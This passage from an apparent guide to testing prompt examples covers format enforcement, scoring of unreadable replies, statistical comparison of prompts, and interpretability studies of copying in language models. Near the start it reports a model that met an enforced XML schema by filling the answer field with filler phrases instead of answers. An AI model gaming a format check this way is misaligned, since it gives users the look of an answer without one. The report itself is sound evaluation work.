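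In other tests, enforcing the format was a larger problem than asking for it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and another 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points when software enforced XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the schema without answering the question.

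The type of enforcement matters too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard maths problems was about 60% with ordinary step-by-step answers and 51% in a mode that only requires valid JSON. Accuracy was 34% when the prompt contained a long schema, and 10% when the service forced the model to reply by filling in the arguments of a function, which left no room for reasoning beforehand.

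To separate these effects, a tester needs a free-answer prompt, a prompt that asks for the format, and the same prompt with the format enforced. A test of the example's effect should use identical enforcement with and without the example. The schema's limits on answers should also match, because they can correct the model's answers. In one task used by Nguyen and colleagues, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema accepted only four-letter answers. Limits of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

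### The order of the fields

A model writes the fields one after another, so the reasons it gives can influence a rating only if it writes them first. If a new example puts the reasons and the rating in a different order, that alone may change the ratings.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured this with survey questions about affordable housing. Gemma 3 12B made the same choice as it did without reasons 98.6% of the time when it gave reasons after choosing, and 64.7% of the time when it gave them before. For Phi-4 14B, the figures were 79.4% and 70.3%. When Phi-4 gave reasons after choosing, those reasons could not have caused its changes, so the request for reasons or ordinary variation between runs must explain them.

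Neither giving the answer first nor explaining first is always better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had a judge model rate texts and found closer agreement with human ratings when the score came before the explanation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), leaving out the explanation before the verdict generally made judgements of easy cases worse, while the effect on hard cases varied widely between models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that software failed to read more of the replies when models explained themselves first.

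The simplest control is to keep the order of the fields fixed, but the model may not write them in the order given in the prompt. *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, a post on a Google developer forum, quotes documentation in which OpenAI follows the schema's order while Gemini sorts fields alphabetically by default. Alphabetical order would put "answer" before "reason" and "team" before "urgency", whatever order the company had written them in. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, models from Gemini 2.5 on keep the schema's order. The tester should still check the raw replies, because software that loads the JSON may rearrange the fields.

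Field names should stay the same too, because they can act as instructions to a model. A field called "careful_urgency" might produce different ratings from one called "urgency". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) studied such effects by putting an instruction in the field name, the prompt, both or neither, while keeping the number, order and types of the fields fixed.

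### Unreadable replies

Suppose the company tries two prompts on the same 100 complaints, for which it knows the right team, and gets these invented results:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | 98 | 62 |
| Readable and correct | 70 | 50 |
| Correct among readable replies | 71% | 81% |
| Correct among all complaints | 70% | 50% |

Prompt B does better if the company ignores unreadable replies, and much worse if it counts them as failures. The overall figure is the relevant one for choosing a prompt, because the software can't use the other 38 replies. But it doesn't show which prompt leads to better judgement. The unreadable replies to prompt B may contain from 0 to 38 right answers, so the model may have been right about 50 to 88 complaints. For prompt A, the range is 70 to 72. Prompt B would match prompt A if 20 to 22 of its unreadable replies contained right answers,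 and a person could check this by reading them.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, introduced separate scores for this problem. One is the share of all replies that are both correct and in the required format. Dividing it by the share in the required format gives an estimate of the model's accuracy regardless of format:

estimated accuracy = (correct and readable) / (readable)

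This gives the 71% and 81% in the table. The estimate is only as good as the sample of readable replies, so Do and colleagues also derive the smallest readable share f that makes it reliable:

f ≥ 1 / (1 + n(ε / (v·s))²)

n is the number of items, ε is the acceptable error, s is the standard deviation of the scores among readable replies, and v is about 2 for 95% confidence. For prompt B, s is about 0.40. With an acceptable error of 5 points, f must be at least 72%, but for prompt B it is 62%. In their own experiments, 78% of the estimates met the standard.

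The formula assumes that the readable replies are typical of all replies. If they aren't, collecting more will not correct the estimate. In an extreme case from the housing study, the only usable pairs of replies from a Mistral model came from prompts that described a Democratic voter, so that comparison would have provided no information about Republicans.

Scoring software sometimes marks correct replies as wrong. On maths problems, Lee and colleagues first extracted answers with fixed rules, which missed many right answers in structured replies. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average loss from structured formats fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent effect came from the scoring. In Markdown, a simple text format, the rules rejected 10.5% of replies that the judge accepted, compared with 3.3% of free-form replies.

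A limit on reply length can have the same effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traced an implausibly low accuracy of 27.2% for Qwen3 8B to replies that were cut off while the model was still reasoning. A tester can spot this problem by checking whether the unreadable replies all stop at the limit, and fix it by raising the limit for both prompts.

The scoring rules in *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), a study of errors in JSON, are a sensible default. Invalid and cut-off replies count as failures in the score for whole items. Scores that need a readable reply are reported with the number of replies they cover. Replies are not retried or repaired. Retrying until a reply is valid would make a prompt that needs three attempts look as good as one that needs one.

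### Biases from the set of examples

Several examples in a prompt can together influence answers in ways that no single example would. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, cite three biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021: models favour the label that most examples have (majority label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words that were frequent in training (common token bias). Suppose the company adds a billing complaint to the end of a list that already contains three. If the model then answers "billing" more often, it may have copied the new example, but it may also be responding to the number of billing examples or to the last example being about billing.

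Balancing or shuffling the order of the examples controls for this. Two billing and two shipping examples allow six sequences of labels, and using each equally often puts each team last half the time. When there are too many sequences to use, the tester can draw a random order for each complaint and use it in both versions of the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) supports shuffling for a related problem, the order in which a prompt lists the criteria for an LLM judge. That order significantly affected scores in 58 of 60 tests, but random and fully balanced orders gave nearly identical results.

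Balancing the labels doesn't remove accidental patterns from the examples. Schoch and Ji chose 16 examples so that one label always had the longest texts and the other the shortest. Five models, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, then did worse on texts whose length did not fit the pattern. The bias generally appeared with about eight examples and usually grew as more were added. In one dataset, a difference of about three tokens in average length was enough to cause it. If the company's billing examples are all long and angry and its shipping examples short and polite, the model may sort complaints by length or tone. The tester can check for a length bias by comparing accuracy on short and long complaints for each team, and can prevent it by choosing examples of similar length.

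Calibration with a content-free input, a technique from the same 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues, estimates the bias of the whole prompt. The tester replaces the complaint with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability c_i of each team i. For a real complaint with probabilities p_i, the corrected probabilities are

q_i = (p_i / c_i) / Σ_j (p_j / c_j)

Suppose the model answers billing 60% of the time, shipping 30% and returns 10% when the input is "N/A". For a real complaint, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. Dividing these by the "N/A" figures and rescaling to total 100% gives 26%, 42% and 32%, so the corrected answer is shipping instead of billing.

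Calibration can overcorrect. If most real complaints concern billing, a preference for billing is partly justified, and a sensible clerk might also send an empty form to one particular team. Calibration can also hide the copying that the test is meant to find, because the example influences the answer to "N/A" too. The tester should therefore report the uncorrected copying rate and use the "N/A" answers to help explain it.

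### The wording of the prompt

Adding an example usually changes other words in the prompt, such as the line that introduces it. Small changes like this can alter many answers without much effect on accuracy. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 11,000 classification items. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, because almost as many answers became right as became wrong.

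*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that found larger differences. One found gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, and in the other, the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B differed by 45 points. These results come from older models, and it is unclear how much newer ones have improved. Salinas and Morstatter found larger models less sensitive to small changes. But *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which sensitivity persists across model sizes, and instruction tuning raises average performance without removing the sensitivity.

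To measure how much the wording matters, the tester can write several versions of the instructions and run each with an example value of 73 and of 27. The pull is calculated by comparing the two runs within each wording, so differences between wordings that affect both runs equally cancel out. Suppose five wordings give pulls of 0.31, 0.24, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.04. Testing only the last would have shown almost no pull, but the average is 0.20, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.32 if these wordings are typical of those the company might use.

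The same prompt can also give different answers when run twice, so the tester should rerun one version unchanged and count how many answers differ. If 6% of answers change between identical runs and 7% change after a rewording, the rewording probably had very little effect.

### Changes in hosted models

When a company uses a model through an online service, the provider may change a default setting or put a different model under the same name, if that name has no date in it. If prompt A ran before such a change and prompt B after it, the difference between their answers may have nothing to do with the prompts.

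*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows how many settings a tester may be unable to control. The study accessed several commercial models under undated names. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to 0 for every model except Luna, whose provider enforced 1.0. The main runs, on 19 September 2026, left the amount of reasoning at the default. For DeepSeek's model, this default was high on the company's own service but undocumented on OpenRouter, the intermediary the study used. The same model name can therefore come with different settings depending on where the tester buys access.

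A tester can run all versions of the prompt in the same period, mixed in random order, so that any change in the service affects them all about equally. Repeating part of the baseline at the end shows whether anything changed during the test. The tester should use a dated version of the model if the service offers one, and explicitly set the temperature, amount of reasoning and length limit where possible.

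### Comparing replies to the same complaints

Even with these controls, two prompts will rarely get exactly the same score. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester should again compare the replies complaint by complaint. Suppose the 100 complaints from the earlier table divide as follows, with unreadable replies counted as wrong:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 42 | 28 |
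| A wrong | 8 | 22 |

The 64 complaints on which both prompts were right or both were wrong do not help to decide between them. McNemar's test uses only the other 36. If the prompts were equally good, each should win about half of these. With b complaints that only A got right and c that only B got right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 8)² / 36 ≈ 11.1

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests, so prompt A is very probably better. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial calculation is safer than this formula.

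The tester should also report the size of the difference, which is 20 points here. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(36 − 4) / 100 ≈ 0.057

which gives a 95% interval from 9 to 31 points.

Comparing answers item by item can reveal changes that don't show up in the average. In the study by Lee and colleagues, asking for a format turned 24.1% of previously correct answers wrong, although average accuracy fell by only about 4 points. This means that roughly 15% of all answers went from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, so the tester also needs an identical rerun for comparison here.

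McNemar's test works only for yes-or-no results. For ratings, pull and other averages, the tester can use the bootstrap described for the queue codes, drawing whole complaints instead of prompts. The study of field names drew 20,000 such samples for its intervals. *Right Values, Wrong Places* treats the number of base items as the sample size, however many models or variants it tests.

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four versions of the example give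 p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two results count as significant, although three are below 0.05.

Lee and colleagues ran 144 tests on the open-weight models and found a significant loss from the format in 72 and a significant gain in four. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about 3.6 significant results in each direction, so chance could account for the gains but not the losses.

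The tester should choose the main comparison, the scoring rules and the number of complaints before looking at any results. Otherwise, it is tempting to count unreadable replies as failures only when that favours the preferred prompt. The report should then contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the comparison of prompts A and B, with invented details, it might include:

| What to report | Entry |
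|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, provider, and any intermediary |
| Dates | 1 to 2 December 2026, both prompts mixed in random order |
| Settings | Temperature, amount of reasoning, length limit, and whether the service enforced a schema |
| Prompts | Full text of both, including examples, their order and the order of the fields |
| Items | 100 complaints, how the company chose them, and one reply per prompt |
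| Unreadable replies | A: 2 in plain prose. B: 29 cut off at the length limit, 9 in plain prose |
| Scoring | Unreadable replies count as wrong, with no retries or repairs |
| Main result | A 70%, B 50%, difference 20 points (95% interval 9 to 31), McNemar p ≈ 0.001 |
| Variation between runs | Share of answers that changed when prompt A ran again unchanged |
| Other comparisons | All of them, including those without a significant result, and the correction used |

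## Tracing a copied answer inside an open-weight model

The tests so far compare what models write, or the probabilities they give to different answers. With an open-weight model, a tester can also change the computation between the prompt and the answer. If the model returns 73 for the cracked kettle, the tester can look for the part of the model that copied the number from the example, disable it and see what the model writes instead.

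### Attention heads and induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers and keep a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer updates these lists, mostly using only what is already in the token's own list. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a query q_i. For each token j up to that point, it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. All of these are lists of numbers, and the head's output is

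output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The weights a_ij add up to 1 and are largest where the key fits the query. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what it takes.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two attention heads in different layers can work together to copy text. In one of their examples, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record. The induction head gives most of its attention to "sat", and its output raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Once the model has written "sat", the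 same steps lead to "on", then to "the".

The company's model is in the same position once it has written `"urgency":`. The example contains the same characters followed by 73, so an induction head would make 73 more probable. Induction heads can match several recent tokens, which lets them distinguish this colon from the one before "billing". The same heads may well help the model reproduce the brackets and field names, which the company does want.

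Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised text could not help. They proposed that such heads, including looser ones that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Long texts repeat many names and phrases, so a model could do well on this measure by copying alone.

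### Swapping activations and switching heads off

A head can put a large attention weight on the 73 without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use the head's output. To find out whether the head affects the answer, the tester has to change that output.

In activation patching, the tester runs two prompts that differ in one respect and copies an internal value from one run into the other. For the urgency field, the prompts could contain examples with 73 and 27, with the same number of tokens so that all positions line up. Let m be log P(73) − log P(27) at the point where the model writes the rating. Suppose m is 1.6 with the 73 in the example and −1.2 with the 27. The tester now reruns the second prompt but gives one head the output it had in the first, and m rises to −0.5. The head's share of the difference is

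share = (−0.5 − (−1.2)) / (1.6 − (−1.2)) = 0.7 / 2.8 = 25%

This shows that the head's output carries information about the example's number and that the rest of the model uses it. The model may not need this head, though, because others may carry the same information. For the same reason, the shares of several heads need not add up to 100%. The tester should also look at the probabilities of other ratings. If only 73 becomes more probable, the head is probably copying the number, but if 68 and 75 do too, it may be passing on something like a general level of urgency.

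Ablation means switching off part of a model to test whether its answers depend on that part. The tester replaces a head's output with zeros or, more gently, with its average over many other texts. Any damage to a model can make its answers worse, so the test needs a control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) switches off the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and compares the result with switching off the same number of random heads. Even with this control, the effect can be small because other heads compensate, or large because the head has several functions.

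### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used both procedures in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* to show that models have two ways of copying. They wrote prompts with a random sequence followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt then repeated the random sequence and the "w". In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so nothing in the prompt pointed to "ax". They took each head's output just before the final "w" in the first version and put it into the second. If "ax" became more probable, the head was carrying information about more than the next token, and probably about the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

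Few heads belonged to both groups. When the researchers switched off the token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Switching off the concept heads had the opposite effect. Neither change stopped the model from copying ordinary English words, which it could do with either group of heads. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

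With 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 7B reworded a sentence that it had previously copied exactly. So in a test with marker details, if the blue wheelbarrow disappears from the summaries after a tester disables the token heads, the model may just be rewording it as "garden cart".

### Function vectors

Neither kind of copying explains how a model gets from "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" to Cairo, because Cairo isn't in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that certain heads produce a compact summary of the task, now usually called a function vector. To extract it, researchers add up the outputs of these heads at the last token of the prompt. They then multiply the sum by a suitable factor and add it to the model's internal numbers for a prompt that contains only "Egypt:". The model tends to answer with the capital, even without examples.

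Swapping activations between translation prompts shows how this differs from copying a concept. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into one that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the concept heads carried the word's meaning. In a similar experiment with function-vector heads, which carried the rule, the model translated the same word but into a different language.

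Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head by shuffling the answers in the examples, restoring the head's average output from intact prompts, and measuring how much more probable the right answer became. At first, switching off either kind of head lowered accuracy. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other, so the researchers repeated the test while leaving on the top 2% of the other kind. In models with over a billion weights, switching off induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, while switching off function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so a result from a very small model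 may not hold for a larger one.

Induction heads may still be responsible when a model wrongly copies 73 in the urgency prompt. In the earlier tasks the right answer was not in the prompt, so exact copying could not have supplied it. The result therefore doesn't show what leads a model to copy a wrong answer.

When a prompt has several examples, the function vector is close to a weighted sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last token could use only one example and the new input, and extracted a vector v_i for each example in this way. The vector for the whole prompt was approximately

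v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

Each weight w_i belongs to a position in the prompt and was the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector on average. When the researchers put the sum into prompts without examples, it also recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

Models do not use all examples equally. The pair "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. In one test on past tenses, three of ten examples were unambiguous, like "go → went". When the researchers prevented examples from exchanging information, these three received 32% of the attention that the function-vector heads gave to examples, close to the 30% that an even split would give. When examples could exchange information, the share rose to 61%.

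To find out why this exchange improves the function vector, Wang and colleagues used a design much like the four prompts with and without a template and a value. They took the queries and keys from a run either with or without the exchange, and did the same for the values separately. If F is the accuracy the vector produces, with 1 for "with exchange" and 0 for "without", the contribution of queries and keys is

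φ = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

where the first number refers to queries and keys and the second to values. This contribution was usually larger and more consistently positive than that of the values. The gain therefore came mostly from where the heads took information, not from changes in the information itself. All of these tasks map one short input to one short output, however. A format example with no input has no such pair, and the study does not show what it would add to a function vector.

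### Training a model without the incentive to copy

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, which suggests that models may have to learn to copy before they can abstract. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training, since switching heads off in a finished model cannot test it.

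Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a model to predict every token better. HAPAX leaves out a token if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the same text, since an induction head could predict it. If U is the set of remaining positions, training minimises

loss = −(1/|U|) Σ_{t in U} log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

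The model still receives the repeated text as input, but its predictions of that text do not count towards the training loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. The researchers trained one model with a billion weights this way and another in the ordinary way.

After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens HAPAX excluded, not how many. The gap had narrowed by the end of training at 19,900 steps, but the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% lower. The HAPAX model also did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks (those whose answer is in the prompt) that showed a significant difference.

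The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, which require the model to produce an answer itself. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in an example by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version without such examples.

| Accuracy at the end of training | Ordinary | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer not in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
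| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer not in the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Much of the ordinary model's success on the sentence-level tasks evidently came from repeating answers in the examples. When the tasks were changed so that answers could not be repeated, the HAPAX model did significantly better than the ordinary model on 26 tasks and significantly worse on two. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time in training.

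The HAPAX model's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% probably overstates how much better it abstracts. In that model, six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy made that token less probable, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. A model that avoids repeating answers has an advantage when every answer in the examples is wrong for the new case. This would also explain why the HAPAX model's accuracy on the sentence-level tasks doubled when the examples no longer contained the right answer.

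The experiment shows that a model can learn to abstract without becoming good at copying, but some copying remained, so it does not show that abstraction needs none. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repetitions, reduced copying further. When the right answer was not in the examples, this version and the ordinary model differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version did better on 16 of them. Absolute scores were low, at 4 to 6% on translation, but a comparison of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX, and the model's abstractive answers depended on them.

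### Models that repeat the whole prompt

Induction heads seem to cause one kind of plain copying, prompt echoing, in which a model repeats the prompt instead of answering it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied echoing in six instruction-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights. They collected 768 prompts likely to cause echoes, half of them by feeding a model's replies back to it as new prompts ten times in a row. They counted a reply as an echo if it began with at least the first 40% of the prompt's tokens.

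Each model answered every prompt 20 times, giving 15,360 replies. The researchers then switched off the heads with the highest induction scores, or 16 random heads as a control. The table shows the number of echoes for five of the six models. It omits Qwen3.5 4B, which produced only ten echoes with no heads switched off.

| Model | All heads on | 8 copying heads off | 16 copying heads off | 16 random heads off |
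|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 764 | 1 | 0 | 715 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 302 | 11 | 6 | 226 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 109 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 7 | 2 | 43 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 53 | 6 | 2 | 54 |

For Gemma, this is about as clear as an ablation result gets. The control is necessary because switching off random heads in Llama also removed more than half of its echoes. The counts don't measure the quality of the replies that replaced the echoes, and a model that had started to write nonsense would also have stopped echoing.

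Another experiment used 128 prompts that had not caused echoes. The researchers started each reply with the first few tokens of the prompt and let the model continue. Gemma echoed 16.1% of the time when given two tokens and 39.9% when given five. OLMo-2 13B echoed 1.8% and 7.9% of the time, respectively. The supplied tokens count towards the 40% threshold for an echo, which makes the threshold easier to reach for short prompts, but the model still had to copy several more tokens by itself.

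Copying can thus continue once it has begun, and a model that follows a format example has already begun to copy. The company's own tests would have to show whether this makes the model more likely to output the 73, because none of these prompts contained a form to fill in.

The cause of an echo is less clear. Prompts that produced echoes in OLMo-2 more often shared their first five words with its training data (33%, compared with 9% for other prompts). The difference was smaller for SmolLM2 (26%, compared with 18%). Five shared words are weak evidence that a model memorised a text.

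### Pruning neurons that favour copying

Researchers can intervene on neurons as well as heads. A neuron is a unit within a layer that computes a single number. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, looked for neurons that favour copying and removed them.

The model's task was to count the vowels in a word. A prompt might give "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where the right answer is 3 and an answer of 2 or 5 counts as a copying error. The experiment used 400 such prompts, none with the right answer among the examples. With two examples, half of Llama 3 8B's errors were copying errors. Some of these would occur by chance. The counts ranged from 1 to 8, so a model that picked a wrong count at random would match one of the two examples 29% of the time, and probably more often if it favoured small numbers. The copying-error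 rate includes these chance matches, so it overstates how often the model copied.

To find the responsible neurons, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a result. Let Δ be the probability of a copied answer minus that of the right answer. The method raises a neuron from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps and measures at each step how sensitive Δ is to a small further change:

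attribution = (w/20) · Σ_{r=1}^{20} ∂|Δ|/∂w, evaluated at w·r/20

They added this up over the example answers and averaged it over the prompts, after putting the scores on a common scale. A high score marks a neuron that appears to favour the copied answer. The score is only an estimate, because it depends on the starting point of zero and treats neurons one at a time, so the researchers also had to test the model with neurons removed. They removed the top-scoring 1 to 10% of neurons in one layer, and chose the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on 100 vowel-counting prompts set aside for this purpose.

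They then tried the pruned models on 18 other tasks without searching for new neurons. The models included GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The table gives some typical results and one of the few losses.

| Model and task | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, next letter of the alphabet | 2% → 15% | 46% → 68% |
| OPT 350M, lower to upper case | 24% → 51% | 92% → 97% |
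| BLOOM 560M, "go" to "going" | 35% → 42% | 57% → 66% |
| OPT 1.3B, country to capital | 24% → 26% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, average of four grammar tasks | 68% → 73% | 89% → 90% |
| GPT-2 Medium, last item of a list | 66% → 62% | 83% → 80% |

Gains were largest in small models with few examples, and the newest model in the table gained only one point with four examples. Pruning random neurons had much less effect. OPT 350M's upper-case score with one example was 23% after random pruning and 51% after targeted pruning. In GPT-2 Small, however, random pruning raised the same score from 24% to 34%, about a third of the gain from targeted pruning.

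Copying errors became rarer. On an object-counting task, their share of Llama 3 8B's errors fell from 10% to 4% with one example and from 24% to 15% with four. Side effects were mostly small, but Llama 3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 12%.

It is less certain that these neurons are specifically for copying. After pruning, three Llama models got slightly better at tasks that require exact copying, and another kept almost all its ability to retrieve facts from long texts. If models used these neurons to copy, removing them should have made these tasks harder. Ali and colleagues suggest that the neurons provide a shortcut when a model is uncertain. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit another, in which the neurons interfere with several kinds of task and a model falls back on copying when it fails. The choice of layer doesn't help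 decide between these explanations, because the researchers chose it for accuracy, not for the number of copied answers.

### Less copying without more right answers

Suppose a model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.30, the right answer 0.12 and everything else 0.58, as in the earlier example with made-up words. If an intervention removed the copied answer and left the rest in proportion, the probability of the right answer would become

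p_r / (1 − p_c) = 0.12 / 0.70 ≈ 0.17

P(copy) would be zero, but the model would still write a wrong answer 83% of the time. Preventing copying does not enable the model to work out the right answer. For example, when Yang and colleagues penalised the copying heads of a small model during training, the model still never wrote the missing form.

An intervention can also remove something the model needs. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that, without examples, a model's internal representation of an input contains information for all possible tasks, and the model's accuracy is close to zero. Examples help the model narrow this information to the relevant task. If the heads that copy an example's answer also help the model identify the task, switching them off may stop it from doing either.

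The company could compare the urgency ratings from three runs: one without the example, one with it, and one with it but with the suspected heads switched off. In the earlier invented results, the mean rating was 52 without the example and 58 with it. If switching off the heads returns the mean to 52 and the JSON stays valid, those heads probably copied the number, and the model can follow the format without them. If the 73s disappear but the mean stays at 58, the example is still influencing the ratings by another route. If the JSON becomes invalid, the test has not separated the number from the format, because both depend on the same heads.

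## What examples do in reasoning, grading, writing and conduct

Whether a model copies examples, generalises from them or is unaffected by them depends a good deal on what the examples are for. Copying is easy to see in the urgency field, because the model can fill it with a number straight from the example. A worked solution, a scored answer or a sample idea offers other things to reuse, such as a method, a scale or a style, and the prompt's writer usually wants the model to reuse some of them.

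### Worked solutions and the format of the answer

A worked solution is an example that shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Researchers began putting worked solutions in prompts in 2022, because models then tended to answer immediately without them. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger models still need worked solutions on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH. Every prompt, with or without examples, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box.

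In GSM8K tests with corrected scoring for every prompt, most models did about as well with eight worked solutions as with none, or worse. In earlier tests, worked solutions had seemed to help because widely used scoring software took the last number in the reply as the answer instead of the number in the box, and so marked some right answers wrong. The researchers first corrected only the score of the prompt without examples. It then scored higher than all the others, but correcting only its score favoured it somewhat.

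Under the old scoring, the examples helped mainly by showing the models how to end a reply. Replacing the questions in the examples with "xxx" lowered scores, and replacing the solutions too lowered them further. Scores fell to the level without examples only when the closing phrase "So the answer is" was replaced as well.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked solutions. Qwen2.5 72B did about as well when half the words in the solutions were replaced with "XXX". Some weaker or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, gained accuracy from them even with corrected scoring.

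But "ignore" seems too strong. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on the GSM8K problems and scored the replies in two ways. The strict method counted only a number written after four hash signs, as in the dataset's own solutions. For the lenient method, they asked the model afterwards to state just its final number.

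| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| One solution from the dataset, strict rule | 60.8% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| One solution from the dataset, lenient method | 72.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| One solution by the model itself, lenient method | 81.6% | 89.5% | 75.8% |

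With one example, Qwen2.5 7B solved most of the problems but almost never used the hash signs. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% under the strict rule and 84.5% under the lenient one. A tester who saw only the strict scores would report a 78-point gain from the extra examples, although the model had become slightly worse at arithmetic.

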